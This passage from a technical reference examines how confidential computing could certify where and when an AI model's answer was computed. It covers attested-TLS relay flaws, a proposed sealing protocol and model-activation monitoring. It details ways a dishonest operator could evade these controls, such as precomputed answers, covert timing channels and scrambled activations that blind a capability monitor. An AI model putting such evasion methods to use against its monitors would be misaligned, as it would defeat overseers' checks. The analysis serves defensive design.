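The severity depends on what an attacker needs. Designs that include the server's public key resist the attack as long as the matching secret key does not leak. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* therefore lists physical access or an advanced attack on the processor as a requirement, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no known exploitation in late March. Sardar and colleagues argue that physical access isn't necessary, because a faulty random number generator can make keys predictable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors as a possible route, but don't claim that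 it broke any attested TLS product.

Stealing the key would be hard for most cloud customers, but easier for a host with physical access to its own servers. Anyone who can extract the TLS key from the enclave's memory, however, can probably extract the supervisor's signing key too, and could then forge certificates without interfering with a connection. The relay findings therefore matter more for prompt privacy than for whether the certificate is true.

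### How the makers replied

The finders reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025. Their September 2026 draft names these implementations:

| Implementation | Maker's response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data | Acknowledged the findings publicly in February 2026 and published an advisory in March |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory on relays on 29 July |
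| Proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body | Archived on 22 July, five days after its maintainers declared it vulnerable |
| Several libraries from Privasys | Published advisories on 3 September and moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake the next day |
| Meta's Private Processing | No advisory in the finders' timeline |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the company's own product among the vulnerable ones. The TLS-a draft was withdrawn on 23 July. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Private Processing vulnerable, although Meta's updated specification already combined a nonce with the server's key. Their assessment predates the latest revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), dated 20 October 2026.

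The draft lists fourteen published advisories and catalogue entries, but they don't all describe the same flaw. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an AMD report with an empty free field, a programming error that a better protocol wouldn't have prevented. The most severe Edgeless advisory concerns policies that failed to detect some substituted software images. The finders also compare severity scores and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But they count two hardware attacks as having no severity because those attacks have no catalogue entry, which makes the comparison shaky.

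Some press coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, presented the problem as one with remote attestation in general. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the researchers broke one way of attaching a report to a connection, while the hardware and the reports still work as designed. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the distinction is correct. For example, a per-output report with the answer's hash in its free field doesn't need TLS to link it to the answer.

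### Three repairs

Mihalcea's document, which Sardar co-wrote, sets out three goals that address these failures, but those goals offer less protection when the host itself is the suspect.

**Binding the report to the finished connection** lets the hospital detect a machine sitting between it and Dublin. That machine would have a separate connection to each, with different secrets, so the value in Dublin's report wouldn't match the one the hospital computed, and the hospital would reject the report. This is the strongest argument for attestation after the handshake. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk named after the paper, Sardar said his group's proposal for such attestation was still undergoing formal analysis.

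*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents another design, TLSLatch, which attests that the server's key share for the current connection originated inside the protected environment. The key share is temporary, so stealing a reusable credential should not be enough to carry out a relay attack. The design keeps the usual check of the service's name.

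**The server should still present an ordinary certificate from a certificate authority alongside the attestation report.** *Separate but Together* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the two assurances add to each other and can fail independently. An attacker who stole the web certificate or broke the enclave would therefore defeat only one of them.

That helps against outsiders, who can't obtain a certificate for the company's name. But the company can obtain one and could install it, with the same secret key, in both Dublin and Singapore. The hospital would see a valid name either way. Mihalcea describes a stricter use of attestation, in which the server proves that its certificate key can't leave a particular security module. The hospital could then use the name to recognise one module, though it would still need to learn where that module is.

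Mihalcea proposes tying each report to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine, which would let the hospital notice a diversion to another copy. The identifier at least comes from a third party if the company rents its servers from a large cloud provider, but if the company owns them, it comes from the party under suspicion. Sardar similarly notes that public cloud customers have to trust the provider for both the machine's identifier and its location.

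An identifier tied to the chip would be harder for the host to choose. AMD's SEV-SNP can derive an attestation key from secrets unique to each processor, so a verifier can tell two processors' reports apart. The hospital would still need a trustworthy list of which processor is in which building, and IETF participants have asked how a client should get the legitimate chip identifiers. The GPU needs its own link to the machine, because a host can also present a report from a GPU in another machine.

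Van Lare instead recommends attesting each enclave before the connection is made and releasing a shared secret only to those that pass. The client and server then build their connection from that secret. He argues that this makes diversion to another location impossible, because an impostor never receives the secret. The method excludes machines without a genuine enclave, but all forty of the company's servers would pass the software check. It singles out Dublin only if whoever releases the secret also checks which machine is requesting it. None of these methods stops a program on the right machine from forwarding the prompt elsewhere.

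### The state of the standard

The IETF has a working group for this problem, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Its charter, on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, requires server authentication alongside attestation and allows for fresh reports on every connection. It also commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification. Sardar (2026) calls SEAT the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter.

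The charter also limits the repairs. The group may define extensions to TLS but may not change its existing messages or the way it derives keys. The relay researchers had proposed changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. By Sardar's account, this would tie the report to the keys for the rest of the handshake, but not to the keys for the data. That change appears to fall outside the charter, so attestation after the handshake fits better.

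By October 2026 the group had adopted only the document on goals and use cases, according to the IETF's list of SEAT documents. The two rival protocol drafts were still individual proposals. One attests during the handshake and adds a way to repeat the attestation later, while the other attests after the handshake using exported authenticators, an existing TLS mechanism. Both had new versions in September. Sardar and colleagues say the first remains vulnerable to relay attacks because its report doesn't cover any shared secret, but they analysed the version before the latest.

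Sardar co-authored the second proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome. But the finders published their ProVerif models for the catalogued flaw, other IETF participants reproduced the results, and several affected makers confirmed them. A company building attested TLS today would be sensible to attest after the handshake, but it has no finished standard to follow.

### A certificate read a year later

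Binding the report to the connection only indirectly helps a regulator who reads the hospital's certificate next year, because the regulator wasn't part of that connection. The exported value depends on secrets that only the hospital and the server had. The hospital can keep the value and give it to the regulator, who can confirm that the report covers it. But the regulator can't independently tell which connection the value came from and has to trust the hospital about that, as with the nonce.

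The regulator can check who signed the answer without relying on the connection. If an outsider had read the prompt, passed it on to Dublin and returned the answer unchanged, the certificate would still be correct, but it wouldn't show that the patient's privacy had been breached.

The supervisor could sign a hash of the exported value together with the answer. The hospital could then check that the certificate belonged to the connection it had used, and the company would find it harder to claim later that the two were unrelated. The certificate fields described earlier include nothing like this hash, so they would not record even a careful check of the connection.

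Evidence of server authentication is easier to pass on to the regulator. With exported authenticators, the server uses the private key for its web certificate to sign a hash that covers the attestation report. If the hospital keeps the authenticator messages and the values needed to check them, the regulator can verify that the holder of the company's key presented this report. The regulator would also need evidence that the certificate was valid when the report was presented, since it may have expired before the regulator checks it.

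A machine identifier inside the signed report is even more useful, because the regulator can check it without anything from the connection. The regulator can compare it with a record of where that machine was on the day, if someone other than the company kept the record. The identifier loses its value if an attacker can forge reports, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues did on Intel TDX (*DDRop*, 2026). Including it also reduces privacy. Mihalcea warns that others can use detailed hardware information to track a device across connections, and a certificate meant for third parties would give that information to everyone who reads it.

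## Cutting the program off while it works

Even if the hospital has confirmed that its connection ends at the Dublin server, the workload there can still forward the prompt to Singapore, wait for the answer, and pass it to the supervisor to sign.

Sealed computation deals with this by having the supervisor seal the workload, which means cutting it off from all other machines while it processes one request. The prompt stays unreadable until the seal is in place. The supervisor doesn't seal the workload for requests that don't need a certificate.

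### The sealing protocol

**The hospital encrypts the prompt under two keys.** One belongs to the workload. The other is a sealing key, which the supervisor published in advance. Opening the prompt takes both:

locked prompt = Encrypt(workload key; Encrypt(sealing key; nonce, prompt))

This stops the workload from forwarding a readable prompt as soon as it arrives. The workload could forward the locked version, but a machine in Singapore couldn't read that either. The hospital has to check that an attestation report covers the sealing key, as it does for the supervisor's signing key. Otherwise the company could publish its own sealing key and open every prompt on arrival.

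**The supervisor isolates the workload and then releases the second key.** When the workload requests the seal, the supervisor closes all the workload's connections except the one to the supervisor. It then sends the key with a signed statement of the time, the place and the system's measurements. If the supervisor sent the key first, the workload could send the prompt out before it was isolated.

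**The workload commits to its answer.** It decrypts the prompt, computes the answer, sends the supervisor a hash of the answer and requests release. If the workload instead waited for the seal to end and then fetched an answer from Singapore, that answer wouldn't match the hash.

**The supervisor lifts the isolation and signs a closing statement.** This statement contains the hash and the time and place at which the isolation was lifted. The workload sends the hospital the answer and both the opening and closing statements. Both statements include the hospital's nonce, so the company can't combine the opening statement from one request with the closing statement from another.

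The argument for the certificate then has three premises:

1. Before the seal, nobody at the company could read the prompt.
2. During the seal, nothing entered the workload from outside.
3. The workload fixed its answer before the seal ended.

If all three hold, every computation that depended on the prompt took place inside the seal. Other computations could have happened anywhere. For example, the company may have trained the model in Oregon and loaded stored replies from Singapore the night before.

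Stored replies are a problem when prompts are predictable. A triage form with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled in 1,024 ways. The company could compute all 1,024 replies in Singapore and have the Dublin workload look up the right one. So the first premise must be that nobody could read or guess the prompt, which is realistic for a doctor's free-text description of a patient but not for a short form.

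### Reused keys and second attempts

Noema's proposal leaves open some details that can make the argument fail. The analysis of those details and of the harder cases that follow is this reference's own, except where a source is named.

If one sealing key opens many prompts, a workload that receives the key for one patient's prompt can keep it and open the next patient's prompt before any seal is in place. To prevent this, the supervisor could create a new key for every request. More simply, it could keep the key, decrypt the inner layer itself, and give the workload only the prompt. It would then also read the nonce directly instead of relying on the workload to report it.

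After the seal ends, the workload knows the prompt. It could send the prompt to Singapore, fetch a different answer, and request a second seal for the same prompt, committing to the fetched answer. Accepting each nonce only once prevents this until a restart. After a restart, the company could encrypt the prompt again, with the hospital's nonce, under the new process's sealing key. The hospital can catch this with an eighth check, which confirms that the process that signed the certificate is the one whose sealing key the hospital used.

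The eighth check also stops the company from using restarts to pick a convenient answer, but the workload can still choose among several answers within a single seal.

### Which way the seal blocks

The proposal distinguishes three settings:

- **Inward sealing** keeps information from entering while the seal is active.
- **Weak outward sealing** keeps information from leaving while the seal is active.
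- **Strong outward sealing** keeps what the workload learned under the seal from ever leaving. The supervisor blocks outgoing data and afterwards resets the workload's memory to a snapshot taken just before the seal.

To outsource the hospital's prompt, the company has to get the prompt out and the answer back in. Blocking only the way out is not enough, because the company may already have guessed the prompt or been told it, or may find a small leak that the supervisor missed. A proof of place therefore needs inward sealing, which prevents the answer from arriving during the seal however the prompt got out.

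A system can keep a prompt secret without keeping the work in one place. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes Talaria, which handles the client's data inside a confidential virtual machine and outsources part of the model's computation to the cloud in masked form. The cloud provider learns neither the prompt nor the response. But this protection doesn't depend on where the outsourced part runs, so a hospital using Talaria would have privacy but no evidence of where that part ran.

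The hospital may also want strong outward sealing, because a certificate based on inward sealing alone could be correct even if the company kept a copy of the patient's details. A memory reset would erase that copy, but it would also erase the answer, so the supervisor itself would have to deliver the answer. It should encrypt the answer for the hospital, since a dishonest workload could otherwise copy the prompt into its answer for the company to read in transit.

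Noema suggests implementing inward sealing by blocking the container's inbound connections. That alone leaves gaps, because the workload can still receive replies over connections it opens itself. The supervisor has to stop all incoming data, including data on connections that were already open before the seal. It also has to deal with files on the host's disk, which the host could rewrite with the Singapore answer while the workload waits.

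The host can also signal the enclave without sending it any data. It controls how much processor time the enclave gets, so it could pause the enclave in a pattern that the workload reads as bits. A page of text compresses to a few thousand bits, and at ten bits a second it would take several minutes to arrive. Limiting how long a seal may last would make this impractical for long answers, but a short message such as "urgent" would still get through in seconds.

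### Earlier work on confining secret code

More than eight years before Noema's post, Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built *Ryoan*, a working system that confined secret code inside enclaves so that people could use services such as genetic health reports without trusting the provider's software. A provider's program may use files and the network freely while it loads. Once a user's data arrives, the program can no longer make requests to the operating system and works only with files already in memory. It can process the data only once, and the sandbox then resets it to a checkpoint taken before the data arrived.

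Ryoan confines a program to stop data from getting out, but the confinement also blocks the usual ways for data to get in. The program receives all its input before it starts and can't read from the host's disk or network afterwards, and a sealed workload needs the same restrictions.

Hunt and colleagues took unusual care over indirect leaks. A program could hide information in the length of its output, so Ryoan pads or cuts every output to a size that depends only on the size of the input. A program can also signal through how long it runs, but if it may stop only at one of eight preset times, it can leak at most three bits per request this way. They proposed fixed running times to close this channel but didn't implement them. They left leaks through the processor's caches and memory access patterns to other work.

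Ryoan slowed four test applications by between 27% and 419%. The health classifier slowed the most because it did only about a millisecond of work per request, so fixed overhead took up most of its running time. Image recognition, at about two seconds per request, slowed the least. A language model also takes seconds to answer, which suggests that its slowdown would be closer to 27%. But the tests used a 2016 laptop, without a GPU in the enclave, and Hunt and colleagues had to emulate processor features that Intel hadn't yet released.

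Ryoan's virus scanner took 24 seconds to load its database and about an eighth of a second to process an email, so reloading the database after every email would have been impractical. Restoring only the changed memory from a checkpoint took less than 10 milliseconds. A supervisor that offered strong outward sealing for large models would need similar checkpoints for GPU memory, because model weights also take a long time to load.

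Later systems adapted the idea. *Chiron* (2018) modified Ryoan for machine learning services and used several enclaves together to train a model. Its users trusted the sandbox instead of the provider's code. In *PRIVATON*, Subramanyan put a WebAssembly sandbox inside an enclave and gave each program an explicit list of permissions. His employer, Credora, used the system to assess the credit of cryptocurrency trading firms.

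*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with a commercial language model. Google wanted to keep the weights and code of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite secret, and outside evaluators wanted to keep their test prompts secret from Google, so the model processed the prompts inside an enclave with one Nvidia H100.

Trask and colleagues planned to confine the secret code by restricting what it could call. Most of a model's code is calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The owner can hide the order of those calls while software confirms that each one is on a list of operations that never access the network. The plan only partly worked in this test, because removing Google's proprietary operations would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not inspect that code or check it against the list. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute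 (AVERI), which supplied the evaluators, knew this and accepted it.

Noema's seal avoids that problem because a supervisor can cut off a container without knowing what runs inside it, but it relies on the operating system to keep the container closed. The Gemini test shows that a company will run a proprietary model under such conditions on current hardware. The test isn't evidence about proof of place, since its goal was secrecy and nobody tried to pass in an answer from outside.

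### When the user helps the company

Now suppose the regulator is the one who needs convincing. The hospital signed a contract to have patient data processed in the EU, but it gets a discount when the company uses its Singapore servers. The hospital sends the company the prompt in plain text an hour early. The Singapore servers compute the answer, and the company loads it into the Dublin workload. The hospital then sends the same prompt encrypted. The supervisor seals the workload, which copies out the prepared answer and commits to it.

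Every signature is valid and every statement by the supervisor is true, but the first premise is false, and only the hospital and the company know that. The certificate is therefore good evidence for an honest user who kept the prompt secret, but much weaker evidence for anyone who suspects the user. A regulator already had to trust the hospital about when it chose the nonce, and now also has to trust that it kept the prompt secret.

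The regulator can rule out prepared answers in a test by choosing the input. The evaluators in the Gemini experiment used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, so nobody could have prepared answers. But a successful test is little evidence about other requests. A rigged workload can pass every test the regulator sends by computing the answers to unfamiliar prompts in Dublin and using prepared answers only for the prompts it recognises.

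Adding a random string to the hospital's real prompt doesn't help either, because the workload can ignore the string and return the prepared answer.

A random seed, the starting value for the random numbers a model uses to choose its words, works better. If the seed stays secret until the workload is sealed, nobody can know in advance which answer it will lead to. If the model has two plausible next words at each of twenty points, someone preparing answers in advance would need over a million of them. The regulator could supply the seed in encrypted form, or the supervisor could generate it inside the seal and record it in the certificate, so that the regulator wouldn't have to take part in every request.

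To check whether the workload used the seed, somebody has to rerun the model and compare the outputs, which the regulator may be unable to do if the model is secret. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which aims to catch stolen model weights, suggests having a separate server rerun a sample of outputs. The server's code can be simple and slow. Several independent teams could each run such a server, so that an attacker would have to compromise them as well as the main server. The numerical differences described earlier would still affect these reruns.

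Even a perfect check of the seed wouldn't cover the whole computation. Before a model writes its first word, it processes the entire prompt and stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, which it uses for every later word. This step doesn't depend on the seed, so the company could process a long patient record in Singapore and send the cache to Dublin before the seal. Only the writing would then happen in Dublin. And if the only possible answers are "urgent" and "not urgent", the company can prepare both.

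*Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) compares proofs based on enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its details. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger check of the computation because they don't require trust in the hardware, but they take far more computing power to produce. A regulator could use one to confirm which model gave an answer but not where it ran, because a computer in any country could produce the same proof.

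The most complete fix would require the company to give up some secrecy. The supervisor would run inference code that the regulator can read, and that code would compute the answer from the prompt, with no way to substitute a prepared one. The weights could stay secret, although someone would still have to check that no answers are hidden in them. More modestly, the supervisor could record how much work the GPU did during the seal. The workload could fake this with pointless arithmetic, but the company would then use as much European GPU time as honest processing needs. A company whose European servers are full would therefore have no motive to cheat.

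### Servers that handle many requests at once

A GPU is much more efficient when it processes many users' requests together. Popular serving programs use continuous batching, in which new requests join the batch and finished ones leave while the others are still running. A seal around the whole workload would stop requests from joining or leaving every time the hospital wanted a certificate.

The company could collect a fixed batch of, say, thirty locked prompts, seal the workload, open the prompts, and unseal the workload after the last answer. This satisfies the three premises for every user in the batch. But a patient's two-line answer would have to wait for someone else's long essay, and the times in its certificate would cover the entire session. Hunt and colleagues warn of a separate risk when a program handles several inputs before a reset, because it can gather secrets from one input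 and leak them slowly while processing the others.

Leaving the batch open is worse, because if requests can enter and leave during the seal, the company can pose as another user. It can then send the hospital's prompt out as that user's "answer" and bring the answer from Singapore back in as that user's next "prompt".

The alternative is to seal only one request's data and let the rest of the batch move freely. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that comes close to this, though their aim was to protect each user's data from other users. They first demonstrated an attack on a server running an old version of vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Two users, Alice and Bob, each sent the server a greeting. The researchers exploited a known bug to make the server use Alice's key-value cache for Bob's request, and Bob got a reply addressed to Alice.

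In GIFT, only a small trusted program called the monitor controls the GPU. The serving program decides what should run next, but it sees only encrypted text. The monitor records which user owns each region of GPU memory. It also has a rule for every GPU routine that describes how data moves from inputs to outputs, worked out in advance from the source code. Before a routine runs, the monitor applies the rule and refuses to run the routine if the result would mix two users' data.

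This reduced throughput by at most 5%. A version that ran the monitor and GPU inside enclaves reduced it by up to 7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, which outsiders could plausibly review.

A supervisor with such records could certify that the hospital's answer drew only on the hospital's data and the model's weights, even while other requests started and finished. But Shi and colleagues do not aim to ensure that results are correct. A serving program could steer an answer through its choice of GPU routines without breaking any of their guarantees, so a proof of place would need further checks. The monitor also needs the source code of the GPU routines, and a company may consider its fastest ones trade secrets. Without the source code, developers have to estimate the rules by observing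 the routines, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge can miss some flows.

### Models spread over several machines

The largest models don't fit on one server, so their seal has to surround a group of machines, each with its own supervisor. Every supervisor must close the seal on its machine before any of them releases the prompt, and none may open it until the workload has committed to its answer. The machines must also encrypt the links between them and attest to each other, or the company could secretly add a machine in Singapore to the group. The certificate must list the region of every machine.

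Ryoan already linked enclaves on different computers. An initial enclave attested all the others and set up encrypted channels between them, and the user checked the resulting layout. But data in Ryoan may flow only one way, with no loops. Servers that run a language model together exchange intermediate results for every word, so they would need a different layout. The group could still have a closed outer boundary if every member accepted data only from the others.

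There is little practical experience with this so far. Trask and colleagues used one GPU and name clusters of many machines as their next step. Shi and colleagues ran GIFT without enclaves on a server with eight GPUs, but had only one H100 to test the enclave version on.

### Agents that need the internet

An AI agent that searches the web or books appointments can't work under an inward seal. One option is to copy what it needs into the enclave beforehand, as Ryoan does with files. The hospital's treatment guidelines would fit easily, but the web is too large to copy.

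The company could instead seal each stretch of work between web requests and issue a certificate for each stretch, but this protects only the first stretch. When the seal opens for a search, the workload still has the patient's prompt in memory and can send it to Singapore along with the search. The search results also arrive before the next seal closes, so by the second stretch the company may know everything the model will be asked to consider. To keep the first premise true, the supervisor would have to perform the search itself and keep the workload isolated throughout.

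The supervisor would then act as a gateway that permits requests to certain sites and records a hash of every exchange. The certificate would show that the workload was isolated apart from these exchanges. The strength of this evidence depends on which sites are permitted. An answer from Singapore is unlikely to reach the workload through an official drug database, but it could easily do so through a site where anyone can post text.

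*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) offers a possible format for such rules. It criticises Ryoan for supporting only single requests from single users. For longer-running computations, it proposes a manifest that lists the datasets and programs involved and who may access which inputs and outputs. The enclave includes this manifest in its attestation, so a hospital could read it before sending a prompt and decide whether the access it allows is acceptable.

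### Monitoring what the model does

A sealed workload could still be helping someone plan a cyberattack. The proposal's monitoring claim is meant to cover this, by having the supervisor measure which of the model's capabilities a request used. The supervisor would do this in stages:

1. It finds the model's activations in GPU memory. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text.
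2. It learns which activation patterns belong to a capability. A government safety institute, for example, sends prompts on a dangerous subject, with a hidden message that only the supervisor can read. The message identifies the institute and tells the supervisor to store the patterns as, say, capability 42.
3. It compares the activations of later requests with the stored patterns and adds any matches to a running total.
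4. An authorised party asks for the total.

The supervisor keeps totals instead of reporting on every answer, because a user who could see whether a prompt had triggered capability 42 could reword the prompt until it no longer did. Noema also proposes dividing the totals by the user's location to support sales limits for each country.

The only evidence is Noema's memory-labelling experiment, which covers the first stage. Neither of Noema's posts reports a test of matching patterns to capabilities or of keeping totals.

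A dishonest company could defeat the later stages in several ways. For example, because the inference code is secret, the workload could scramble its activations with a reversible transformation and change the transformation after the institute had recorded its patterns. The model would give the same answers, but the supervisor would find no matches. Even an honest company would make the recorded patterns out of date whenever it retrained the model, and the institute would have to record them again.

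The total also has no obvious unit. If we counted the words written while a pattern was active, a long history of chemical weapons would score higher than a short, correct answer about how to make them.

GIFT's records could make the first stage more reliable. Its monitor uses the source code to determine what each GPU routine reads and writes, so it wouldn't have to infer this from access patterns, and it could identify which activations in a batch belong to which user. It tracks who owns the data but not what the data means, so the problem of recognising a capability would remain.

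Another weakness is that the supervisor shares a virtual machine with the workload, so a workload that broke out of its container could interfere with the monitoring. *RealmEye* (2026) considers an attacker who gets into a confidential virtual machine, tampers with a model's results, and alters the operating system to hide the traces. It proposes introspection, in which a separate program examines the virtual machine from outside. A monitor placed outside would be harder for the workload to reach, but the hospital would have to trust one more program.

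For now, a supervisor could accurately certify that a known monitoring program ran during the seal and reached a given total. Before a regulator could rely on that total, someone would have to measure how often the program misses a capability that the company is trying to hide.

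## Proving when an output was produced

A date on the hospital's certificate could refer to when the server computed the answer, when the supervisor signed a hash of it, or when someone outside the company first saw the certificate. These events must happen in that order, because the supervisor can't sign the hash of an answer that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can see a certificate before the supervisor has signed it. So if the computation can't have happened before a certain time, neither can the signature, and if someone outside the company had seen the certificate by a certain time, the other two events had also happened by then.

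### An eight-second window inside a twelve-second one

Suppose the hospital's request runs like this:

| Time | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The hospital creates a nonce and sends it with the encrypted prompt | Hospital's |
| 10:00:01 | The supervisor seals the workload | Supervisor's |
| 10:00:09 | The workload has committed to its answer, and the supervisor lifts the seal | Supervisor's |
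| 10:00:12 | A public log records a hash of the certificate | Log operator's |

If the hospital trusts the supervisor's clock, it knows that the work fell within eight seconds.

Without that clock, the nonce and the log still bound the time of signing. Nobody knew the nonce before 10:00:00, so the supervisor signed after that. The log holds a hash of the certificate, and the certificate holds a hash of the answer, so both existed by 10:00:12. These bounds are 12 seconds apart, but they come from two different clocks. If the hospital's clock and the log's disagree by two seconds, the true window could be anywhere from 10 to 14 seconds long.

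The hospital knows when the answer arrived, but the regulator wasn't there and needs the log to establish the time.

The outer bounds also limit how wrong the supervisor's clock can be without being detected. If the host had set the clock back by an hour, the certificate would give 9:00:01 as the start of the seal, before the nonce existed, and the hospital would reject it. The eight-second window could be at most one second too early or three seconds too late without contradicting the nonce or the log.

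The supervisor also has to read its clock at the right moments, because the host can pause any of the enclave's virtual processors at any time. The supervisor should take the opening time before it releases the prompt, and the closing time after it receives the answer's hash. A pause then lengthens the window, but the work still falls inside it. If the supervisor released the prompt before reading the clock, the host could pause the supervisor between those two steps while the workload carried on, and the certificate's start time would be too late.

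### When a fresh nonce accompanies an old answer

A nonce by itself limits only when the signature could have been made, not when the output was produced. If the hospital sends the prompt in plain text before the nonce, as in the earlier example, the company can produce the answer before the nonce exists.

The nonce therefore sets an earliest start time for the computation only if nobody outside the hospital could read or guess the prompt before 10:00:00. The seal then moves the earliest start to 10:00:01, because the workload can't read the prompt before that.

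The same gap exists in attestation generally. The IETF's *RFC 9334* explains that a nonce can't show how long a value existed before it was collected for signing. For example, a device might record a value at boot and store it until a network connection is available. A later IETF draft, *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (2026), defines freshness to mean that the evidence belongs to the current exchange, though individual claims in it may be older.

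The region and the GPU's identity are claims of this kind, since the supervisor may have determined them well before the hospital's request. The IETF's remedy is for the enclave to state how old a value was when it signed:

greatest age = (time of check − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time value created)

The hospital measures the first difference and the enclave measures the second. If the hospital checks the certificate ten seconds after sending the nonce, and the supervisor reports that its location measurement was four minutes old at signing, the measurement is then at most four minutes and ten seconds old. The two clocks don't have to agree on the time of day, but the enclave's clock has to run at the right speed.

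### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish freshness, which differ mainly in who needs a trustworthy clock:

| Method | How it works | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier sends a random number and the enclave signs it | The verifier can time its own exchange, and nobody can predict the number | An extra message exchange, and a record of every outstanding nonce |
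| Timestamp | The enclave signs the current time | The enclave has a trustworthy clock that roughly agrees with the verifier's | Keeping the clocks synchronised |
| Epoch identifier | A distributor regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and the enclave signs the latest one | The distributor is honest and its messages arrive promptly | Coarser timing, and one more party to trust |

Nonces suit the hospital because it takes part in the exchange anyway. Of the three methods, only a timestamp lets a later reader see the time directly, but the IETF notes that many enclaves have access only to a clock they don't protect.

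Epoch identifiers are meant for systems with many participants, such as a large verification service where keeping track of every nonce would be difficult. Messages take time to spread, so a verifier normally accepts the newest identifier and the few before it. With one-minute epochs, the verifier could date the evidence only to within a few minutes.

The method also lets an attacker target the identifiers. Altering them could keep everyone in one epoch forever, but signatures prevent that. Delays are harder to prevent, and the IETF acknowledges that a secure transport can't stop them. In the hospital's case, the company controls the network around its own servers, but delaying identifiers there would only make its certificates look stale. To pass off old evidence as fresh, it would have to delay the identifiers on their way to the hospital's verifier.

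*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft still in progress, specifies formats for these identifiers. One variant lets a group of verification servers share a secret key, so that any of them can recognise a nonce issued by another without a stored record of it. The nonce holds a time and an authentication code in at most 64 bytes, so it fits in the free field of a TDX or SEV-SNP report.

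### The verifier that didn't compare the nonce

All this depends on the verifier comparing the nonce it sent with the one in the evidence. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that other developers use as a reference, didn't make this comparison for one kind of evidence.

In his earlier experiment, his own minimal verifier had rejected a replayed TPM quote. He then sent the same kind of quote to Veraison and found that it did not detect replays. Veraison created a nonce for each session, and the TPM included it in the signed quote, but Veraison's code for this quote format, tpm-enacttrust, checked only the signature and the software measurements, not the nonce. An old quote from a machine that had since been compromised would therefore still pass.

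The omission was easy to miss because Veraison copied the nonce into its signed verdict from its own session record, not from the quote. A reader who saw the nonce there would naturally assume it had matched.

Veraison leaves it to the code for each evidence format to compare the evidence's nonce with the session's. Sokolov read that code for five formats and found that three, including the one for AMD's SEV-SNP, made the comparison. The two TPM formats didn't, though he ran the code to confirm this only for tpm-enacttrust. His fix extracts the nonce from the quote and adds a policy that compares it with the session's. With the fix, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected the same quote in a new one.

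He used an emulated TPM again, but that matters little here because the fault is in the verifier's logic. He reported it on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds replay tests. A maintainer approved it, but it doesn't include the comparison policy. Anyone who relies on Veraison for TPM evidence should check that their installation has such a policy.

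The hospital can easily test any verifier by sending it yesterday's evidence in a new session. If the verifier approves that evidence, its verdicts don't show whether evidence is fresh, whatever nonce they display.

### Where an enclave gets its time

Intel and AMD processors have a timestamp counter that goes up at a fixed rate. A program can use it to measure how much time has passed, but it doesn't give the date. How much the host can interfere with the counter depends on the type of enclave.

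**Intel SGX** protects a single program, called an enclave, and leaves the operating system under the host's control. First-generation enclaves had to get the counter's value from the host. Newer versions can read it directly, but *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the host can interrupt the enclave and change the counter's offset or speed before the enclave resumes. *Triad* (2023) notes that an enclave cannot determine how long such an interruption lasted.

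*Triad* groups enclaves on different servers. After an interruption, an enclave stops giving out the time until it gets a new timestamp from another enclave or, failing that, from an outside time server. But Bettinger and colleagues describe how a host can make an enclave's clock run fast by delaying some of the messages used to set its speed. The other enclaves adopt the fastest clock in the group, so one dishonest host can push the clocks on honest servers arbitrarily far ahead. *TriHaRd* tolerates a minority of dishonest hosts, and its enclaves compare clocks but never adjust their own to match a peer's.

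A TPM can also supply the time, but it takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Bettinger and colleagues report that an attacker can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. An eight-second session could then appear to last anywhere from 5.4 to 10.6 seconds.

**Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP** protect a whole virtual machine and give the supervisor a much better clock. On TDX, if the host shifts the counter while the virtual machine is stopped, the processor detects the change and refuses to resume normally, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025). AMD's optional SecureTSC feature gives each virtual machine a counter that rises steadily regardless of what the host does to its own counter. This paper and *TriHaRd* are about SGX and take these descriptions from other documents, so neither independently tested the protections.

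Even on TDX, the operating system inside the enclave may ignore the protected counter. HeyBearSoftware quotes Intel's documentation on this in *Verify secure time stamp counter (TSC) from within TDX*, a question on Intel's support forum. Under KVM, a common Linux hypervisor, the guest by default prefers kvm-clock, which relies on values from the host. Intel's security specification for Linux guests recommends turning kvm-clock off with a start-up option. The enclave's measurements cover the start-up options, so the hospital can confirm this setting remotely and should accept only reference values for supervisors that run with kvm-clock off.

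Amazon's Nitro enclaves use the host's clock. A hospital that distrusts the host therefore can't rely on a Nitro certificate's own timestamp, only on the outside bounds on when the output was produced.

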